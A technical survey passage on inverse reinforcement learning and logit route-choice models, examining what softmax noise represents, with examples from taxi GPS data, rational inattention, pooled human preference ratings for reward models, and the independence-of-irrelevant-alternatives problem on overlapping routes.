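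The error comes from using a log-sum for something the driver doesn't control. A log-sum is the right value for a junction, where the driver sees the options and takes the best. Using it for the bridge treats luck as if the driver had chosen it. In the 2008 distribution over trajectories, the bridge is open on 99.97% of the trips that head for it, although it is really open on half of them. No policy could produce such a distribution. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) points out more generally that the trajectory solution may not split into a policy and the given transition probabilities. Causal entropy avoids the problem because each action's probability depends only on what the demonstrator knows at the time.

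An observer who uses the 2008 formula to learn what drivers want will have the opposite bias and underestimate the reward of crossing the bridge. Suppose that drivers behave as the causal version predicts and 12% of them head for the bridge. If the observer already knows the rewards of the safe road and the detour, they will conclude that crossing the open bridge has a reward of −4.3 instead of −1. They will think drivers dislike the bridge, when in fact drivers are sensibly avoiding a gamble.

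### The same model as Gumbel shocks

The recursive logit contains no preference for randomness, but the average benefit that the driver gets from its shocks equals the entropy bonus in the maximum causal entropy model, which has no shocks. For example, suppose the expressway is worth −5 to the driver and the river road −6, with μ = 1. On mornings when the driver takes the expressway, its shock averages 0.31. On mornings when the driver takes the river road, its shock averages 1.31, because a larger shock is needed for the driver to choose it. Kang proves that the average shock on a chosen option a is −μ ln π(a) in general. Over all mornings, the shock on the chosen road averages 0.58, which is μ times the entropy of the choice.

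Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, prove the equivalence for problems without a final step, and credit the finite case to Ermon and colleagues' 2015 study of migrating herders in East Africa. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, find that two estimation methods, maximum causal entropy IRL and Rust's nested fixed-point method, follow the same gradient and so give the same reward weights.

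Rawat and Rust set out the conditions under which the two models are the same. The shocks must be additive, independent Gumbel draws with a common μ, as in the recursive logit, and must carry no information, given the observed state, about past shocks or future states. The entropy bonus must have weight μ and the same discount factor as the rewards. The feature-matching derivation also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features, but the likelihood version works with other reward functions too, including neural networks.

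The shocks should also average zero, as in the recursive logit. However, Kang shows that in a discounted problem that never ends, a different average only adds the same constant to every value and does not change the policy. When all the conditions hold, the two models predict the same probability for every sequence of states and actions, so no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them. Whether the entropy term represents a hidden reward, the effort of thinking or error is a matter of interpretation.

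Conversely, additive independent shocks from a common distribution can produce softmax choices only if that distribution is Gumbel. *Extreme Q-Learning* (Garg, Hejna and colleagues, 2023) includes a proof, which goes back to McFadden. The result assumes that independent additive shocks are behind the choices and that the softmax holds across different sets of values, not just for one observed policy. A single policy proves very little, since any policy π that gives every action some probability is a softmax policy for some reward. Rawat and Rust give the simplest example, a reward of ln π(a|s).

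Nor does the entropy route avoid the choice of a noise distribution. Mai and Jaillet show that other measures of randomness correspond to other assumptions about shocks. One of their examples replaces entropy with

$$\sigma \sum_a \sqrt{\pi(a|s)\,(1-\pi(a|s))}.$$

The alternative measure corresponds to shocks with mean zero and standard deviation σ that otherwise follow whatever distribution is most favourable to the demonstrator. For the earlier commuter, who took the expressway on 249 mornings and the river road on one, the softmax with μ = 1 implies that the expressway is better by 5.5. The alternative measure, with shocks of the same standard deviation, implies a gap of about 20. For a driver who takes the expressway 73% of the time, the gaps are 1.0 and 1.3. The choice of Shannon's entropy therefore matters most for options that people rarely take.

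The converse requires at least three options. With two, only the difference between the shocks matters, and Gumbel shocks are not the only ones whose difference has a logistic distribution. Developers use the two-option case to train language models on human comparisons. A rater picks the better of two responses, and the *Bradley–Terry model* gives the probability of picking the first as 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/μ)). This is the recursive logit with a single decision, two options and nothing afterwards.

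### What the principle justifies

Ziebart and colleagues give a reason for choosing the policy with the most causal entropy. Suppose an observer predicts a demonstrator's actions and receives a penalty of −ln p for each action, where p is the probability the observer gave that action. An opponent may choose any true policy for the demonstrator that matches the known feature totals. Predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy makes the observer's worst possible average penalty as small as it can be.

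In the three-route network, an observer who predicts shares of 58% for BC, 42% for A and nothing for BD faces an infinite penalty if some drivers take BD. If the observer instead predicts 58% for BC and 21% each for A and BD, the average penalty is 0.97 however the 42% of drivers who don't take BC divide between the other two routes. This is a good argument for caution when an observer knows only the average length, but it gives no reason to believe that drivers split evenly between A and BD. If link D is badly signposted and no driver takes it, the method still assigns it 21% of trips, unless the researcher adds a feature that distinguishes the two routes.

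The principle also doesn't describe how people make mistakes. Gleave and Toyer write that the entropy bonus lets the method model suboptimal actions as random mistakes, but that is an interpretation of the formula, and the derivation contains no evidence for it. The feature totals include systematic mistakes, so the regretful smoker's daily cigarettes become one of the averages that the policy has to match.

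Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a policy matching the demonstrator's feature totals earns the same true reward as the demonstrator, but only if the features include everything the demonstrator cares about. The guarantee applies to the random policy that imitates the demonstrator. A machine that instead maximizes the inferred reward will follow a different policy, with different feature totals, and may earn more or less true reward than the demonstrator.

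The 2010 paper tests the second use on a simulated helicopter that has to hover in place. The researchers generated five 100-step training flights by adding random noise to the actions of an optimal controller. They then inferred a cost function from these flights and built the best controller for it. This controller did better than the demonstrations when measured by the true cost. A rival method, which looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations are clearly the best, did poorly. Because the costs in this problem are quadratic, the new controller is guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrations, but this guarantee may not hold in other problems. The experiment also provides little evidence about demonstrators whose errors have a pattern, since the errors here were random by design.

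### Taxi routes and Google Maps

The method was first applied on a large scale to taxi drivers' routes. For the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS to record 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained their models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the remaining 7,403. They described the network's more than 300,000 road segments with 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. To save time and limit loops, they considered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes.

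Each model had to predict a driver's route from its start and destination. One alternative to maximum entropy was the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which applies a softmax to the ordinary optimal values and so ignores the shocks at later junctions. This makes a route's probability depend on where it branches off. If three routes are equally good but two of them share their first road, the Boltzmann-rational model gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, whereas maximum entropy gives each route 1/3.

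| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, but only by a small margin when predicting the most likely route. Always predicting the fastest route matched 72% of the distance. The advantage was larger for probabilities, where maximum entropy gave the recorded routes almost three times the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model did, on a geometric average. Its predictions matched nearly 80% of the distance, which Rawat and Rust incorrectly describe as predicting nearly 80% of paths. The model got at least 90% of the route right on only 53% of trips.

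*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application, which has hundreds of millions of states. According to Rawat and Rust, the reward function has 360 million parameters and the data cover 110 million trips. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16–24% worldwide. The method uses the softmax model only in part, because solving for a random policy on a network of that size takes a lot of computation. It combines random policies, which are more robust, with planners that need less computation and return a single best route. A planning horizon controls the trade-off between the two.

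This is strong evidence that IRL can learn useful route preferences at scale, but weaker evidence for the model's account of noise, because the gain also reflects a very large reward function and a great deal of data. The taxi study comes closer to testing that account, since the maximum entropy and Boltzmann-rational models used the same features and differed in how they treated randomness. But it scored both on how well they reproduced the drivers' routes, so correctly predicting a driver's habitual mistake counted fully toward a model's score.

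A later study of taxis in Shanghai suggests that some of what a simpler model would treat as random shocks can be predicted from the road and the trip. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) point out that the recursive logit and maximum entropy IRL both assume that a road has the same reward wherever the driver is going. They used a neural network to adjust the reward to the destination and other circumstances of the trip. Their model predicted routes better than conventional choice models did, even to destinations missing from the training data.

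## What the noise stands for

Even in a model as detailed as Zhao and Liang's, the recorded features do not explain every choice. The recursive logit attributes all the unexplained choices to Gumbel shocks, but its formula does not specify what a shock represents. This matters most for a *helper*, a machine that acts on the inferred reward, because its designers must decide whether it should respect the shocks or correct them.

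The driver in the earlier example takes the expressway (worth −5) on 73% of mornings and the river road (worth −6) on the other 27%. On the river road mornings, the driver may have had an errand, made a mistake, wanted some variety, or found it too much trouble to check the traffic. Or the data may come from different drivers, 27% of whom always prefer the river road.

The first four explanations apply to a single driver, so we can work out what happens under each if a self-driving car takes over. The table gives the average value of a trip when μ = 1. In the row for costly information, the driver initially thinks the two roads are equally likely to be the one worth −5, while the car knows which one it is.

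| What the noise is | The driver chooses | The car always takes the better road | The car picks at random, 73% to 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tastes | −4.69 | −5.00 | −5.27 |
| Mistakes | −5.27 | −5.00 | −5.27 |
| A liking for randomness | −4.69 | −5.00 | −4.69 |
| Costly information | −5.38 | −5.00 | −5.27 |

One unit of reward is worth four minutes here. A car that always takes the expressway, the better road, saves the driver about 65 seconds per trip if the noise consists of mistakes. If the noise consists of tastes, the car leaves the driver worse off by the equivalent of 75 seconds per trip, because it takes the expressway even on mornings when the driver has a good reason not to.

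### Tastes hidden from the observer

Economists mostly interpret the shocks as tastes that the person knows and the analyst doesn't. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki call this difference in information the key feature of their own model of random choice. In Rust's model, the person's full state is the pair (s, ε), where ε contains the shocks, and the person follows an ordinary optimal policy for that state.

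A helper that accepts this reading should leave the choice to the driver, or find out what the shock is before acting. Copying the driver's frequencies makes things worse, as the last column of the table shows, because a car that takes the river road on a random 27% of mornings will usually pick the wrong mornings.

The recursion itself contains the taste reading. Rawat and Rust write the soft value so that the average shock on the chosen action, −μ ln π(a|s), is visible:

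$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\,r(s,a) - \mu \ln \pi(a|s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The middle term is never negative, and it is larger for rarer actions. If a driver takes some exit on 1% of visits to a junction, the formula adds a hidden benefit, averaging 4.6μ, each time the driver takes it. This makes sense if the driver takes the exit only when there is a strong reason to. If the driver takes it by accident, the formula still adds the benefit, and it also assumes that the driver anticipates the benefit of such accidents when planning the trip.

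Rawat and Rust use the same equation to split the value of each action into two parts, one from the rewards the observer models and one from the shocks. Suppose a junction leads to two roads worth 0 and −2, with μ = 1. The driver takes the better road with probability 0.881, so the modelled rewards average −0.238. The shocks add 0.365, which gives the junction a soft value of 0.127, more than the value of the better road.

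Even as a theory of tastes, the model is a little odd, because its driver learns of each shock only on reaching the junction. A real driver with a child to drop off knows it before leaving home. The model can still give the right frequencies for whole routes, but it is unrealistic about when drivers know of their errands.

### A liking for randomness

If the bonus term is entropy rather than a shock, the driver values randomness itself. Rawat and Rust attribute this reading to the IRL literature, which they say uses entropy to enforce a direct preference for mixed policies. They find it hard to see why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. Their description fits the mathematical objective better than it fits the beliefs of IRL researchers, since Ziebart and colleagues did not need to assume that taxi drivers value unpredictability.

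A more plausible version is ambiguity aversion, which *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion* (Fudenberg and Strzalecki, 2015) lists among the possible sources of random choice. Someone who is unsure how good each option is, and dislikes that uncertainty, may randomize to avoid relying entirely on one of them, and can then act as if maximizing expected utility plus entropy. A helper could then do as well as the driver by choosing at random with the driver's frequencies. This is the only row of the table in which imitating the softmax policy is the best thing for a machine to do.

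### Three drivers at one junction

Most IRL researchers who want to learn human values treat the noise as human error. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) uses a softmax to model choices that people themselves admit are suboptimal. Its example is someone who crosses a city by taxi because taxis have worked well before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An observer shouldn't conclude from this that the person likes sitting in taxis.

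Treating the noise as error leaves open whether people foresee their own errors. In the Boltzmann-rational model they don't. Cundy and Filan also describe a self-consistent version, in which the person plans with the average reward they will get, errors included.

*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) had already defined the *agent quantal response equilibrium*, which includes this kind of foresight. Its players choose with noise and assume that the others do too. The equilibrium treats each decision point as if a separate agent controlled it, so it also covers one person who expects to make errors later.

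At the junction with roads worth 0 and −2, all three kinds of driver take the better road with probability 0.881, but they value the junction differently before they reach it. Suppose each driver first chooses between driving to the junction at no cost and taking a third road worth 0, using a softmax with μ = 1.

| Driver | Value of the junction | Probability of driving to it |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, ignores later noise | 0 | 0.50 |
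| Recursive logit, welcomes later noise | 0.127 | 0.53 |
| Foresees its own errors | −0.238 | 0.44 |

The recursive logit driver seeks out the junction because they might find something good there, while the driver who foresees errors avoids it because they might choose badly, just as someone on a diet might avoid walking past a bakery.

Suppose drivers are of the third kind, and an observer who knows what all the roads are worth fits a recursive logit. Only 44% of drivers will go to the junction, but the model predicts 53%. To match the 44%, the observer has to give the link to the junction a reward of −0.365, although its true reward is zero, and so mistakes the drivers' caution about their own errors for a dislike of the link.

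The models also assign different probabilities to whole routes. In the earlier three-route network, the recursive logit gives the equally good routes A and BD the same probability, 0.212. A driver who foresees errors takes A with probability 0.325 and BD with probability 0.182, because BD passes through a junction where the driver can make a mistake. The ratio of A to BD is then 1.8 instead of 1. An observer who is sure that drivers care only about length could use this ratio to tell the models apart. If every link can have its own reward, however, the observer can fit either pattern with either model.

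McKelvey and Palfrey reanalysed an experiment in which the conclusion about what people value depends on which reading is used. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. If both are perfectly selfish and rational, the first player takes the larger share at once. Real players often pass, and researchers had explained this by supposing that some are altruists. McKelvey and Palfrey found that a model of noisy play can account for the behaviour without altruism. A selfish player who expects the other to make errors has a reason to pass, since the other may pass too and let the pot grow. A helper should share the money on behalf of players who pass out of altruism, but not on behalf of selfish players who pass because they expect errors.

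Cundy and Filan note that in models with foreseen errors, the self-consistent policy is not unique in general, so the same reward can lead to more than one prediction. They had no trouble with this in practice. The discounted soft value, by contrast, always has exactly one solution.

### A built-in liking for larger menus

A log-sum rises with every option added to it, however bad the option is. At a junction with one road worth 0 and fifty worth −2, the soft value with μ = 1 is 2.05, well above the good road's 0, though drivers take one of the bad roads 87% of the time. This is reasonable if the noise represents tastes, because one of the fifty independent draws will probably suit the driver very well that day. But a driver whose noise represents mistakes gets −1.74 on average and would be much better off if the city closed the fifty roads.

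Fudenberg and Strzalecki built a more general model to study this property. They subtract κ ln n from the value of a menu with n options, where κ measures *choice aversion*, the person's dislike of large menus. With μ = 1, the value of a menu becomes

$$\ln \sum_{a} e^{q_a} - \kappa \ln n.$$

The standard discounted logit has κ = 0. In a single choice the penalty is the same for every option, so it cancels and the model predicts the same softmax for any κ. The value of κ matters only when an earlier decision affects which menu the person will face.

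They illustrate this with a student who can start work now, which leads to one job, or go to college, which leads to a choice between two. If all three jobs are equally good, college is as pleasant as work, and there is no discounting, the standard model predicts that two-thirds of students choose college, purely because it leads to two jobs rather than one. With κ = 1, the predicted share is one half.

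The model also gives an exact rule for when a person wants another option. Adding option b to a menu of n options makes the menu more attractive if

$$\pi(b) > 1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{\kappa},$$

where π(b) is the probability of choosing b from the larger menu. With κ = 0 this is always true. With κ = 1 the person wants only options that they would choose more often than average. In the earlier junction, drivers take the road worth −2 about 12% of the time, so they would rather not have it at all if κ is above 0.18. At κ = 1 the junction is worth −0.57, lower even than for the driver who foresees errors. The extra loss is the effort of avoiding errors, which under this interpretation costs more the further the person's choices depart from picking evenly at random.

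Menu choices show how much a person values having options, but not whether the noise in their final choice is error. Suppose people choose between a single item and a menu of two items that they pick equally often. A person with κ = 0 prefers the menu, and a person with κ = 1 is indifferent. That indifference could mean the noise is error, but Fudenberg and Strzalecki point out that κ = 1 also fits someone who has real taste shocks and finds it a burden to consider more options.

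Timing is harder to reconcile with the taste reading. Suppose someone will receive a prize in a year and can pick it either now or then. If the shocks were changing tastes for the prizes, waiting could only help, because by then the person would know which one they wanted. The standard discounted logit instead predicts that the person prefers to pick now, because its shocks attach to the act of choosing, the shock on the chosen option is positive on average, and an impatient person wants that benefit soon. Fudenberg and Strzalecki show that people with κ = 0 always prefer to decide early, while people with κ of at least 1 prefer to put decisions off. They see this as a further reason to allow for choice aversion, to the extent that people do tend to postpone decisions. They also write that they would sometimes prefer one great option to a menu that adds several awful ones, because choosing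 takes effort and people make mistakes.

Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, applied such a penalty to road networks, based on the number of roads at each junction, and estimated its size from GPS data. In their model, a new road can leave drivers worse off. Transport researchers already knew that congestion can cause this, an effect called Braess's paradox, but in this model it can happen on empty roads. In the standard recursive logit, a new road never leaves drivers worse off. A planner who uses its soft values to measure how much drivers benefit from a network will therefore count every additional road as an improvement, including roads that people mostly take by mistake.

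### The cost of finding out

The fourth explanation starts from a person who wants the best option and doesn't know which one it is. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, let this person study the options before choosing, in any way they like, at a cost of μ for every unit by which they reduce the entropy of their beliefs. The best strategy leads to the choice probabilities

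$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp\big((v_a + \alpha_a)/\mu\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big((v_b + \alpha_b)/\mu\big)}.$$

The weights α come from what the person believed before looking. Each α_a equals μ times the logarithm of the person's average probability of choosing a across all the situations they might be in. If the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and cancel, leaving the ordinary softmax. Matějka and McKay offer this as a foundation for the logit that doesn't need Gumbel shocks.

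When the options do not look alike beforehand, the weights can affect choices more than the true values do. Suppose the expressway is better than the river road by 2 on 80% of mornings and, because of accidents, worse by 2 on the rest. With μ = 1, the driver does best to check a little, and so takes the expressway on 89% of all mornings and on 53% of mornings with an accident. An observer who knows about the accidents and fits an ordinary softmax to those mornings will conclude that the expressway is better by 0.13, when it is worse by 2. The difference of 2.13 comes from the driver's prior expectation, which the observer has mistaken for a preference. If the expressway were better on more than 88% of mornings, the driver would never check.

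A helper with live traffic data should take the river road on the bad mornings, correcting the noise just as it would correct mistakes. But the driver was not being careless, since checking more thoroughly would have taken more effort than it was worth. A helper that shows the driver more information to study may make things worse, because the driver's attention is limited.

Matějka and McKay's model also predicts that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. No random utility model allows this, because when the shocks are tastes, a new option can only draw people away from the old ones. Suppose a driver always takes the river road because the expressway is usually jammed and checking isn't worthwhile. The city then opens a bridge that is very fast when the expressway is jammed and very slow otherwise. Checking is now worthwhile, and the driver takes the expressway on days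 when it turns out to be clear.

Rawat and Rust object that this is a model of a single decision, and that a sequential version would have to track how the person's beliefs change. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) solves such a version, in which the person can give up some reward before each action to learn about a situation that may change. The solution is the dynamic logit with an extra term in the reward, μ ln q(a), where q(a) is how often the person would choose a at that point, given their past actions and any free information but averaged over everything they haven't found out. Steiner and colleagues call this a *predisposition*. The extra term penalizes unusual actions, so an action that the person takes 1% of the time carries a penalty of 4.6μ. In Rust's reading, a rare choice is evidence of a hidden benefit of −μ ln π. Here almost the same expression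 is a penalty, because the person had to learn something surprising before the action seemed worthwhile.

One of their examples shows how this can look like a preference. A person tries to match one of two equally likely conditions in each of two periods, and earns 1 for each match. If the chance that the condition changes between periods is below about 16%, the best plan with μ = 1 is to investigate once and then repeat the first action whatever happens. An observer who sees both the conditions and the actions might conclude that the person likes to stick with what they have.

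### Information missing from the record

The observer may also lack information that the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. Every decision is correct, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Standard IRL then infers that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. In the softmax, B's estimated value exceeds A's by 1.1μ. A machine that corrects the supposed mistakes will give B to every patient, including the quarter who need A.

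This is mathematically the same as Rust's taste reading, since the doctor sees a shock that the observer doesn't. But here the shock is a fact about the patient that someone could have written down. The right response is to measure blood pressure, or to leave the decision to the doctor until the machine can measure it.

Benac and colleagues developed a method to estimate how much information of this kind a dataset might lack. They fit a reward to the recorded data with a version of maximum causal entropy IRL. They then keep that reward fixed, allow a separate small adjustment to it for each patient's record, and search for the smallest total adjustment that makes the doctors' actions look close to optimal. If the recorded data already explain the actions, no adjustment is needed. In tests on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records, removing more information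 led to larger adjustments, but the adjustments stayed small when the removed information was irrelevant to the decisions.

The method can't show that the doctors were right, because it assumes that they were. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that the choice depends on whether one has more trust in the doctors' expertise or in the completeness of the data. A large adjustment means that either a lot of information is missing or the doctors make many mistakes. In both cases the fitted reward is a poor guide to treatment, so the size of the adjustment is still useful to know.

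### Several people in one dataset

In the last explanation, nobody behaves randomly. If 73% of drivers always take the expressway and 27% always take the river road, the pooled data look exactly like data from one noisy driver. If the data identify who made each trip, the apparent noise disappears when the observer looks at each driver separately. Developers of language models often train on pooled comparisons from many raters without including which rater made each one.

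Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the raters' choices but is absent from the model's input *hidden context*. The term covers the identity of the rater, facts that only the rater can see, and also plain error, which they represent as one more hidden variable. They proved what happens when a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to such data. The fitted reward ranks the responses by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that a response beats the others:

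$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a \text{ beats } b).$$

This follows from the same condition as in maximum entropy IRL, that observed and expected quantities have to agree. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings are the same. (They include a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the order.)

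A win rate measures how many people prefer something, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20. Showing it would then be worth 3.2 units per user on average. The softmax is fitted only to the 80–20 split, so it estimates that the typical user would lose 1.4μ.

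Pooling can also overturn a majority. Say 60% of raters prefer response A to B and B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the other responses 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so B has the higher Borda count and receives the higher reward. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. B may well be a good compromise, but nobody decided to combine the raters' views this way. Pooling preferences this way also gives raters a reason to misreport them, since someone who wants A to win can help by ranking B last.

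When the noise consists of differences between people, a helper should find out which kind of person it is dealing with instead of respecting or correcting the noise, so that the student who needs the grant hears about it. As a first step, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that estimate a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested these models on a well-known dataset in which some raters judged how helpful a response was and others how harmless. The range was wide where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, exploit this conflict. When the researchers made the model cautious about responses with a wide range, it preferred the harmful answers much less often.

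### When prediction is enough

A traffic planner who only needs forecasts can argue that it doesn't matter what the noise stands for as long as the predicted frequencies are right. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly accept that a reward inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour, but they add that it must match them as faithfully as possible when the aim is to learn what someone wants. Tran and colleagues warn that a flexible reward can absorb measurement errors and the effects of roads that were never available to the driver.

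Steiner and colleagues provide the clearest support for this defence, and also show where it stops working. Suppose people face costly information and an economist fits Rust's dynamic logit to their choices. The model will fit as well as the correct one, and it will correctly predict what the same people do when they face the same problem again. The estimated reward will be wrong because it includes the predispositions, but the error won't affect these predictions.

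The error matters once the problem changes. Rust used his model of Harold Zurcher's bus garage to predict how many engines the company would buy at other prices. If engines become more expensive, Zurcher will replace fewer of them. If inspecting the buses takes effort, he will also check less often whether an engine needs replacing, so his purchases will fall by more than Rust's model predicts. The model leaves out this second effect because it treats the predisposition as a fixed part of the cost of replacement.

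Steiner and colleagues make the same argument about a study of migration in which John Kennan and James Walker estimated surprisingly high costs of moving house. Few people move in any given year, and if finding out about wages elsewhere takes effort, part of the estimated cost reflects that effort. Kennan and Walker used their estimates to predict the effect of a subsidy for moving. Under rational inattention, the effect would be larger than they predicted, because the subsidy would also give people a reason to find out what they could earn elsewhere.

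## Independence between options: overlapping routes and near-duplicates

Whatever the noise stands for, it tends to affect similar options together. For example, a driver with an errand on the east side of town has a reason to take any road that leads there. But in the recursive logit, each road at a junction has its own independent shock, however similar the roads are. The model therefore predicts that people will choose a kind of option more often simply because it comes in many versions. When they don't, an observer who uses the model concludes that they dislike that kind of option.

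### Irrelevant alternatives

In a softmax, the odds of choosing option a over option b are exp((v_a − v_b)/μ). No other option appears in this formula, so adding or removing other options doesn't change the odds. This property is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA).

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so they pick "dog" and "cat" equally often. If the list also includes "feline", the softmax has to keep the odds between "dog" and "cat" even, and it gives each of the three words a third. Adding a synonym for "cat" therefore lowers the predicted share of dog lovers from a half to a third.

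The recursive logit applies a softmax at every junction, so IIA holds there. IIA also holds between whole routes, because a route's probability is proportional to exp(R(σ)/μ) and the odds between two routes therefore depend only on their own rewards.

If the city closes one route, the model raises the probability of every other route by the same percentage, regardless of how many roads each one shares with the closed route.

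### Two routes that are nearly one

Mai and colleagues show the problem with this on a small network. A driver can go left, along a single route, or right, along a road that forks in two shortly before the destination. All three routes have the same total reward. One would expect half of drivers to go left and a quarter to take each right-hand route, but the recursive logit predicts a third on each route.

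The model predicts extra drivers on the right because it draws two new shocks at the fork, as large as the ones at the origin even if the last stretch is only a hundred metres long. On average, the better of the two roads is worth μ ln 2 more than either would be alone, which raises the value of the right-hand road at the origin by the same amount, so two-thirds of drivers take it. This is another case of the model assigning more value to larger menus. An equal split among the three routes would make sense if drivers picked blindly from three lines on a navigation screen, but not if their reasons for going right apply to both right-hand routes.

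Now suppose an observer sees half of drivers go left and a quarter take each of the other routes. The left route is twice as popular as either alternative, so the observer infers that it is better by μ ln 2, or about 0.69μ, although the drivers are indifferent. In the earlier commuting example, where μ was 1 and a unit of reward was worth four minutes, this error is worth almost three minutes. A self-driving car that maximised the inferred reward would go left even when the left route was two and a half minutes slower.

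With n near-copies on the right, the false preference is μ ln n. This grows slowly with n, but n can double with each fork in the road. If the right-hand road passes five small forks in a row, each with two equally good branches that soon rejoin, there are 32 versions of the route and the false preference is about 3.5μ, or 14 minutes.

We cannot tell from these frequencies alone whether the drivers prefer the left route or the model's assumption about the noise is wrong. Closing one of the right-hand routes would help us tell. If the drivers prefer the left route and the shocks are independent, the odds of taking it over the remaining right-hand route must stay at two to one, so the share going left rises from a half to two-thirds. If they are indifferent and the two right-hand routes are nearly the same to them, the share stays at about a half.

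### A test on real trips

Routes overlap throughout a road network, so independence should fail on real trips. Mai, Frejinger and Bastin (2014), in *A Misspecification Test for Logit Based Route Choice Models*, applied White's (1982) general misspecification test to the Borlänge data. The test compares two measures of how much information the data contain about the weights. One is how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, and the other is how much the contributions to its slope vary from trip to trip. If the model is right, the two measures agree apart from sampling error.

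They first tried the test on simulated data, for which the model was true. They generated as many trips as in the real data, between the same origins and destinations, using known weights, such as −2 for travel time and −1 for a left turn. The test did not reject the recursive logit, with p-values of 0.98 and above. For a version with an overlap correction called link size, one p-value was only 0.06, but it rose to 0.41 with ten times as many trips.

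On the real trips, the test rejected all four models: the recursive logit and a logit over a sample of complete routes, each with and without a correction for overlap. The largest p-value was 0.003. The corrections clearly improved the fit. In the recursive logit, the link size correction made the average observed trip about 15% more probable. But the test rejected the corrected models just as strongly.

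Fok and Paap (2019) warn in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* that tests of this kind are known either to miss real problems or to reject correct models too often. False rejections are unlikely here, since the test did not reject the correct models on simulated datasets of the same size. However, a rejection does not identify what is wrong. Mai and colleagues mention omitted variables as another possible cause, and differences between drivers or errors that persist from one junction to the next could also produce this result. The p-values also do not measure how far the inferred rewards are from the true ones.

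### Changing the rewards

*Link size* is the correction that takes the least computation. The researcher first runs a recursive logit with rough guesses for the weights and records what fraction of the traffic between an origin and a destination would use each link. This fraction becomes an extra feature of the link, usually with a negative weight, which makes routes less attractive if they use links that many other routes also use.

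In the three-route network, the plain model predicts that a third of traffic takes the left road and two-thirds takes the shared road on the right, with a third on each branch of the fork. Summing these shares along each route gives a total link size of 1/3 for the left route and 1 for each of the other two. With μ = 1, a weight of −1.04 on link size restores the expected split of a half on the left route and a quarter on each of the others.

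The correction depends on how the mapmaker divides roads into links. If the mapmaker adds a node in the middle of the left road, that road becomes two links and its link size doubles to 2/3. With the same weight, the model now predicts that only 41% of drivers go left. IIA also returns whenever the network changes, unless the researcher recalculates every link size.

A harder question for inverse reward learning is whether the link size term belongs in the reward. *On the similarities between random regret minimization and mother logit* (Mai, Bastin and Frejinger, 2017) notes that link size makes the utility of one option depend on the others, so the model may no longer be consistent with people maximising a random utility. If the term only corrects how the model treats noise, a machine should drop it before choosing routes for people. But links that many routes share also tend to be busy,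 so the term's weight might partly reflect a real dislike of traffic.

The same paper tests models in which drivers minimise regret. Each road's score depends on how it compares, feature by feature, with the other exits from the junction. These models break IIA even though their Gumbel shocks remain independent, and one of them predicted held-out trips better than the other models in the comparison. So a violation of IIA doesn't prove that the noise is correlated, because people may instead be judging each option against the others.

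### Changing the noise

The *nested recursive logit* leaves the rewards alone and gives each link k its own noise scale μ_k, which applies to the choice at the end of that link. The probability of a route is then

$$P(\sigma)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,s_{t+1})+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}{\mu_{s_t}}\right).$$

Because the scales differ, the value of each link along the way no longer cancels, and what remains of it is

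$$V(s_{t+1})\left(\frac{1}{\mu_{s_t}}-\frac{1}{\mu_{s_{t+1}}}\right).$$

Since V(s_{t+1}) depends on every route from that point to the destination, the odds between two routes now depend on which other routes exist.

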